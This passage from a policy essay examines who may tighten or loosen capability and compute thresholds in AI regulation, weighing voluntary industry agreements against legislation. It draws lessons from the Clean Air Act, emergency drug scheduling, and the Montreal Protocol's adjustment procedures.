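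### Who would make the changes

The companies would have to give somebody at least three powers: to choose and replace the test text, approve new measures, and decide whether safeguards are good enough for the next limit. The third is the hardest to use fairly. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a research prototype or a system that catches almost all dangerous behavior in daily use. A company that had already trained the next model would have a strong reason to accept the prototype.

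If every change needed unanimous consent, a company could not loosen the limit on its own. Rivalry might even help, because a company far behind the leaders would gain from keeping them at the limit while it caught up, so it would examine their safety claims closely. But once it reached the limit too, all the participants would want to go past it. Unanimity would also let any one company block a tighter limit. With majority voting, the companies could tighten the limit over an objection, but a company that lost the vote could leave the agreement.

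Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they expect the participants to amend the standard as they discover loopholes. This is probably the best version of a voluntary agreement. The third party would need access to unreleased models, since Anthropic's published curve includes three internal ones, from August, September and November. It would also need income that did not depend on the companies' approval, which independent index makers already have difficulty getting.

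Loosening the limit could have larger effects than the change in the number suggests. While the limit holds, companies can keep discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models, and when it loosens, they can apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang, and would also restrict research on training methods to reduce it. They still think a delay is worthwhile, since time gained now may matter more than faster progress later. Whoever loosened the limit would have to judge how much models could suddenly improve, which the old loss figures would not show.

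Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could further that aim. A government forum like this could bring the companies together to decide on metrics, but they would still need rules on who proposes a change and who can refuse it.

### A voluntary limit or a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants much of this in legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

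Anthropic has started with a shorter, voluntary wait. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei would put into law, and Anthropic can shorten it whenever it chooses, as each company can change its own framework. Anthropic has a reason to accept a longer wait only if its rivals must accept it too, which is the main argument for legislation.

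A law could bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, and a public official could decide whether safeguards were adequate. But somebody would still have to define "much stronger" before the waiting period could apply, and a definition based on loss or an index score would raise the problems described above. Congress would have to either fix the definition in the statute or let an agency revise it. If an agency could revise it, companies would at least have to argue for a looser definition in public.

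A voluntary agreement could begin much sooner, and the companies could correct a badly worded test in days. But American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products, even for good reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected public safety as a defense. An agreement to share test methods would be easier to defend than a joint ceiling on capability. Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk by authorizing the limits, and in return could require a public body to approve changes.

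### Deciding what counts as "capabilities" work

Some researchers would limit the work that companies do instead of the models they produce. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into research to make AI more capable. In its example, a company uses 66% of its compute for this research without a limit and 20% with one. Under the limit, it could use much of the rest to serve customers.

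This approach avoids the difficulty of measuring a model's capability, but it requires a definition of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any computing work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running AI inside the company to support these activities. They admit that the term is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

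The wording of the definitions could lead to disputes. Capabilities work is defined as having "any" positive effect on capabilities, and other research as having only "minimal" side effects on them, so a project with a small positive effect fits both. Suppose a company with a 20% limit spends 18% of its compute on training experiments and 6% on a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning, which makes the model safer and slightly more useful. The company has spent 24% and broken the limit if the tool counts as capabilities work, but only 18% if the tool's effect is considered small enough to ignore.

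Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use the remaining compute in ways that greatly increase capabilities. That is reasonable for small projects well below the limit, but a company told to cut its share from 66% to 20% could avoid much of the cut by relabeling work. Dean and Larsen list such misclassification among the attacks that worry them most. Disputes over labeling would resemble those over which operations count toward a compute threshold, except that an auditor would also have to judge what a research project might lead to.

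Under their plan, companies would log every job, classify it with a mixture of AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third party would check the results. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Each report would also describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, so outsiders could see both the definition's wording and how the company applied it. To expose a convenient redefinition, the auditor should draw the sample and, whenever the definition changes, also classify the same projects under the old wording.

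## Comparing the procedures on a tightening and a loosening change

A waiting period that stops officials from weakening a rule can also stop them from repairing it. Two hypothetical changes illustrate this, both to a law that puts extra duties on AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

In one case, the regulator wants to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the law covers too many ordinary models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 24 exceed 10^26, so the change would exempt 53 models.

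In the other, a developer finds a training method that needs a fiftieth of the usual compute, the same gain Magic announced in September 2026. The developer's new model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, matches an older one trained with 2 × 10^26, and can break into well-defended computer networks. The regulator wants every developer whose model used more than 10^24 FLOP to run a standard hacking test once final training ends. The law would then cover any model that scored above a set level. The developer would learn the result too late to comply with rules about training, but early enough to delay a release.

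### How each procedure handles the two changes

In the table, "est." marks a rough estimate. The other times are legal periods or come from cases described earlier. The last column shows what happens if nobody acts on a proposal.

| Procedure | Proposer | Decider | Who can block | Time to raise the threshold | Time to add the hacking test | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the law | Nobody | The drafters, in advance | The legislature | None, if the formula allows increases | Needs a new law | The formula's next step takes effect |
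| Act of a legislature | A legislator | The legislature | Either chamber; governor or president | 80 days with a prior deal; otherwise 1–2 years or more (est.) | Same | Old rule stays |
| Approval by Congress | An agency | Congress | Either chamber; the president | 1–2 years or more (est.) | Same | Old rule stays |
| Notice period | The executive | The executive | Congress, by passing a law | 60 or 180 days, plus drafting | Same | Change takes effect |
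| EU delegated act | European Commission | European Commission | Parliament or Council | 3–6 months, plus preparation | Same | Change takes effect |
| American rulemaking | An agency | The agency | White House reviewers; courts | 10 months, plus drafting (est.) | Same, or about a month by an emergency route (est.) | Old rule stays |
| International standards body | A member | The members, by vote | A large enough minority | Cannot change a number in a law | About 3 years, plus adoption into law | Old rule stays |
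| Benchmark maintainer | Its staff | Its staff | The agency that must adopt the test | Cannot change a number in a law | Days for a revision, months for adoption (est.) | Old rule stays |
| Company framework | Company staff | Company leadership | Usually nobody outside | Days to weeks (est.) | Same, if a test exists (est.) | Old framework stays |
| Agreement among companies | Any participant | All of them, if it requires unanimity | Any participant | Unknown | Unknown | Old limit stays |

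If nobody proposes a change, the old rule stays under every procedure except the formula. The two changes take about the same time under most procedures, because few distinguish between tightening and loosening. The FRONTIER Act does, but it favors loosening, because an official could raise the threshold while only Congress could add the test.

Suppose each change takes ten months. If the regulator is right to raise the threshold, the delay makes the developers of 53 models spend some money on ten more months of unnecessary reports. If it is wrong, because some of those models were trained with unusually efficient methods, the delay gives outsiders ten months to find those models and object.

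For the hacking test, the same ten months would leave a gap in the law. If one developer a month releases a model using the new method, ten such models will come out before the test begins, compared with one if the rule takes effect in a month. Some developers might publish their models' weights, which no later rule could recall. Wrongly imposing the test is usually easier to undo, although it might lead a small developer to abandon a product permanently.

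### Quick tightening that expires

A statute could let the regulator add the hacking test within weeks, but have the addition lapse unless somebody confirms it. American drug law gives the Drug Enforcement Administration a similar power. With 30 days' notice, it can put a new substance in the most restricted category for two years, with a possible third. In February 2018 it did this for a whole family of fentanyl-like chemicals, because manufacturers kept altering the molecule slightly to escape the existing lists.

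The order closed that loophole quickly. Congress then extended it several times and made it permanent only in July 2025, while some scientists objected that it restricted chemicals nobody had shown to be harmful. An expiry date doesn't force a proper decision if someone can keep extending it, as Congress did here.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has a shorter limit. It can issue an emergency standard immediately if workers face "grave danger", but is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. In November 2021 it used this power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The Supreme Court halted the rule about ten weeks later because the majority thought Congress had not clearly authorized it.

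For AI, six months would be too short for a temporary rule, since ordinary rulemaking takes about ten months, not counting drafting. Eighteen months with no extension seems reasonable. On the day it issues the temporary rule, the regulator should have to publish its evidence and start work on the permanent one. The statute should say explicitly that the emergency power includes adding a new metric, or a court may treat the addition as it treated the vaccine rule. The temporary rule should apply to every model with the dangerous capability, so a government can't use it against a single company it dislikes.

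The AI Act has no emergency route for delegated acts, though some other EU laws do. Under the biocides law, an urgent delegated act applies immediately, and the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. The same clause in the AI Act would let the Commission add the hacking test at once, instead of having to designate the dangerous models one at a time while it waits out the objection period.

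### Compulsory reviews under the Clean Air Act

A loosening can wait for outside review, and American air pollution law shows how well such reviews work. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national limits for six common pollutants every five years. An independent scientific committee advises the agency, which must explain any important departure from that advice. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the five-year review an "action-forcing device" that keeps the limits from falling too far behind the science.

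The EPA often misses its deadlines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 of them across the Clean Air Act's main programs for factories and power plants. It found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against regulation, but government auditors had already found the same problem. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) reported that the EPA had completed many required actions late and that 19 risk assessments were past their eight-year deadline.

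Anyone can sue to make the EPA carry out an overdue review, and environmental groups used to do so regularly. By April 2026, reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue. The carbon monoxide review was the most overdue, since the EPA had last completed one in 2011. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) found no pending suits to force any of these reviews. The groups expected the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike, so they preferred the old limits to new reviews.

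A deadline for reviewing an AI threshold would probably work the same way. Whichever side expected to win the review would sue to enforce the deadline, and the other side wouldn't mind if it was missed. A deadline would still be an improvement on the AI Act, which has none, but supporters of a strict threshold can't assume that a required review will help them.

Outside review also depends on who appoints the reviewers. In 2018 the EPA announced plans to speed up its reviews while disbanding a specialist panel that had advised it on one pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). In 2020 the main committee could not agree on whether the limit for fine soot was strict enough, and the EPA kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. The next administration dismissed the committee's members in 2021 and appointed new ones, who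 all agreed that 12 was too high. New evidence had appeared by then, so the different conclusion may have been justified. But a reviewer meant to slow down a loosening should have a fixed term that a new government can't cut short.

### A quick revision that took years

The soot limit also shows that even an expedited tightening can take almost three years. In June 2021 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the limit without waiting for the next five-year review. It updated its existing scientific assessment with the most relevant new studies instead of starting a new one, and lowered the limit to 9 micrograms in March 2024.

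Even then, states did not have to plan cuts in the areas that exceeded the new limit until the EPA had officially identified those areas. The agency missed its two-year deadline for doing so. A court has ordered it to finish by February 6, 2027 (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*), more than five and a half years after it decided to act. The equivalent mistake with the hacking test would be to adopt it promptly but set no enforceable deadline for the regulator to decide which models had failed.

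The Trump administration then tried to loosen the limit without using any of these procedures. The EPA had told the court that it planned a new rulemaking, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to strike down its own 2024 rule instead. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to avoid notice and comment. The court refused and upheld the limit in June 2026, but opponents have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. An AI law could prevent the same maneuver by barring courts from voiding a metric solely because the agency agrees with a challenger.

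However, the ruling made future loosening easier in one respect, because the court held that the EPA could revise a limit early without the thorough review it must carry out every five years. This shorter route helped the Biden administration lower the soot limit, but an administration could equally use it to raise one, as a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out within days. If Congress wanted to treat the two directions differently, it would have to allow the shorter route only for tightening. Some House members want to slow the whole system down instead. A January 2026 proposal, described by the law firm Baker Botts, would extend the review cycle from five years to ten.

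### Bans on weakening

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA relax a limit, but the agency must then require controls "not less stringent" than those that already applied in areas that had failed to meet the old limit. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* that Congress wanted air quality to improve until it was safe and never to get worse again.

An AI law could copy this by keeping the 53 models under their existing duties after the threshold rose to 10^26. But unlike smoggy cities, most models are replaced within a year or two, and the replacements would fall under the looser rule, so the protection would fade quickly. It would work better if it applied to developers rather than to individual models. A company that already had to write a safety framework and report incidents would continue to do so for its new models above 10^25, and only companies new to the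 field would benefit from the higher threshold. That would be hard on small established firms, which would have duties that an identical new competitor would not.

A complete ban on raising the threshold would be worse. Under the earlier forecast, 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and a regulator that could not narrow the law would have to stop enforcing parts of it. Officials may also hesitate to tighten the threshold if they know they can never undo the change, a problem that the expiry date on an emergency rule avoids.

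### Changes that are both tighter and looser

If a procedure treats tightening and loosening differently, someone has to decide which of the two a change is. This is easy when only a number changes, but often impossible when the metric itself changes. In 1997 the EPA replaced an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, with a limit of 0.08 averaged over eight hours, which it considered more protective. The new limit could not be more protective everywhere, as two imaginary cities show, leaving aside rounding and the averaging of results over several years.

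| Eight hours of ozone readings | Highest hour | Eight-hour average | Old limit (0.12) | New limit (0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour at 0.13, seven at 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.0775 | Fails | Passes |
| Eight hours at 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Passes | Fails |

The EPA's 2004 plan for the change dropped some of the old controls, and the D.C. Circuit struck the plan down in December 2006 (Environmental Law Reporter, *South Coast Air Quality Management Dist. v. EPA*, 2006). EPA (2007) objected that the ban on weaker controls applied only when the agency "relaxes" a standard, and that it had tightened this one. On rehearing, the court kept its reading of the ban (D.C. Circuit, 2007). Industry groups then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department's *National Petrochemical & Refiners Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* still discussed three provisions that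 the EPA had declined to keep. The Supreme Court did not take the case. Ten years after changing the metric, the EPA was still in court over which of the old duties survived.

Judges have little basis for deciding such disputes. In another air pollution case, the D.C. Circuit (1990) considered what it meant for one set of rules to be "at least as effective" as a differently designed set. It found that the comparison became less workable the more literally it read the phrase.

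Replacing training compute with a capability test would raise the same difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value, so a good AI law will have to allow for changes that nobody can classify as a tightening or a loosening overall.

### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the procedure for a change depends on what the change alters, not on whether it tightens or loosens the rules. The parties can use an "adjustment" to change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new group of chemicals, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

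The text of the *Montreal Protocol* sets out how an adjustment works:

1. Experts assess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after formal notification.

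The original rules also required the countries in that majority to account for at least half of world consumption. A 1990 amendment, which UNEP reproduces, replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could outvote the other.

Adjustments can also change the counting method. The treaty multiplies the weight of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone it destroys, and limits the total. If the parties cut a chemical's potential from 0.10 to 0.05, a country could make twice as much of it under the same limit. Changing a potential resembles deciding which computations count toward 10^25, but the treaty requires the same safeguards for it as for changing the limit, while the AI Act leaves most of its counting rules to guidelines.

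In December 1995 the parties agreed to lower one percentage in the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants and foaming agents, from 3.1 to 2.8 percent (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The change took effect eight months later, on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the notice period before the meeting, the process took at least fourteen months. In 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting, according to a United Nations notice. The amendment took more than two years to enter into force, even for the countries that had ratified it.

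Under this system, raising an AI threshold to 10^26 would be an adjustment and adding the hacking test would be an amendment, so the loosening would be quick and the urgent tightening would be slow. The treaty's parties have mostly used adjustments to tighten limits, helped by affordable substitutes becoming available, but we have no reason to expect the same of governments under pressure to raise a compute threshold. The split works well when the next danger will come from something already on the list, but new training methods will often produce dangers that aren't on it.

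### Running the old and new metrics side by side

A regulator can also sort a mixed change by its effect on each model. Suppose it wants to replace the 10^25 threshold with the hacking test. Of the 77 models above 10^25, the test would still cover 26 and would drop the 51 that score too low. It would also add four models below 10^25 that score high enough. Coverage would fall from 77 models to 30, which looks like a large loosening, but the four additions might matter most.

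The regulator could apply both metrics for a year and cover any model that meets either one. The four dangerous models would come under the law at once, while the 51 would wait for an outside review. Nobody would have to decide whether the change as a whole tightened or loosened the rules. Casper and colleagues recommend independent cost and compute thresholds for a related reason: a developer that stays below one may still exceed the other.

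The drawback is that the law would cover 81 models during that year, more than either metric would cover alone. The regulator must also keep the old metric working, which is simple for compute but harder for a test that the best models have saturated. METR could compare its old and new time horizons because it still had access to the models, but a regulator may lose access once a developer withdraws them.

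Before any change, the regulator should publish a list of the models that the rules would start or stop covering. GAO's comparison of supercomputer licenses showed how informative such a list can be. For compute, the regulator would need a breakdown of each model's total. Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemized, auditable report of the compute used for each activity, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or preparing data. Officials could then recalculate every total under a proposed counting rule without asking the companies again. Developers may reasonably want to keep these figures confidential, but the regulator could publish whether each model would be covered without disclosing them.

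A list of existing models does not show how developers will respond to a new threshold. A company may design its next model to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips, so the regulator should repeat the comparison after a year.

### Models under review and the purpose of the rule

A law could also prevent officials from changing a metric to suit a model they are reviewing. Freezing all metrics whenever any review is under way would not work, because the regulator could almost never change them. On the earlier forecast, about 32 new models pass 10^25 in 2026, so if each review takes 60 days, about five are under way at any moment.

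When a loosening takes effect, the law should instead keep applying the old metric to models already under review. A tightening should apply to models already under review too, perhaps after a short grace period. Otherwise, developers would rush to submit models as soon as the regulator announced a stricter test. Companies could adopt the same rule in their own frameworks. Under that rule, Anthropic's late change to its security standard would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

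All of these safeguards work better if the law states what the metric is for. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The D.C. Circuit relied on that purpose to reject the argument that the EPA should have weighed the cost of a stricter soot limit. An AI law might require its threshold to cover every model able to give serious help with a major cyberattack. To raise the threshold to 10^26, an agency would then need evidence that the 53 models could not give such help, and their developers' complaints about paperwork would not be enough.

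Courts can only partly enforce a stated purpose. They defer heavily to agencies on scientific questions, so a regulator with a plausible test result would probably win. They are also slow. The D.C. Circuit heard the soot case in December 2024 and took eighteen months to decide it, partly because the EPA had asked for more time.

### The case against favoring tighter rules

Some people would oppose making tightening easier than loosening. Regulators already have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for disasters but rarely notices when a useful product never appears. If each tightening takes a month and each loosening takes a year, the law may grow stricter even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Small developers would suffer most, because they are least able to wait. The expiry date partly answers this objection, because a quick tightening lapses unless it passes the ordinary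 procedure. But officials could get around the expiry date by issuing one emergency rule after another, so the law should forbid them to reissue a lapsed rule without new evidence.

A higher threshold can also make supervision of the most dangerous models stricter. If the European Commission's 36-person unit had to supervise all 77 models above 10^25, it would have about one person for every two models. With a threshold of 10^26, it would have three people for every two models. Delaying that change for a year to protect the public could leave the most dangerous models with less scrutiny. The regulator could avoid much of this harm by concentrating its staff on the riskiest models during the review, if the law let it supervise the others lightly without exempting them.
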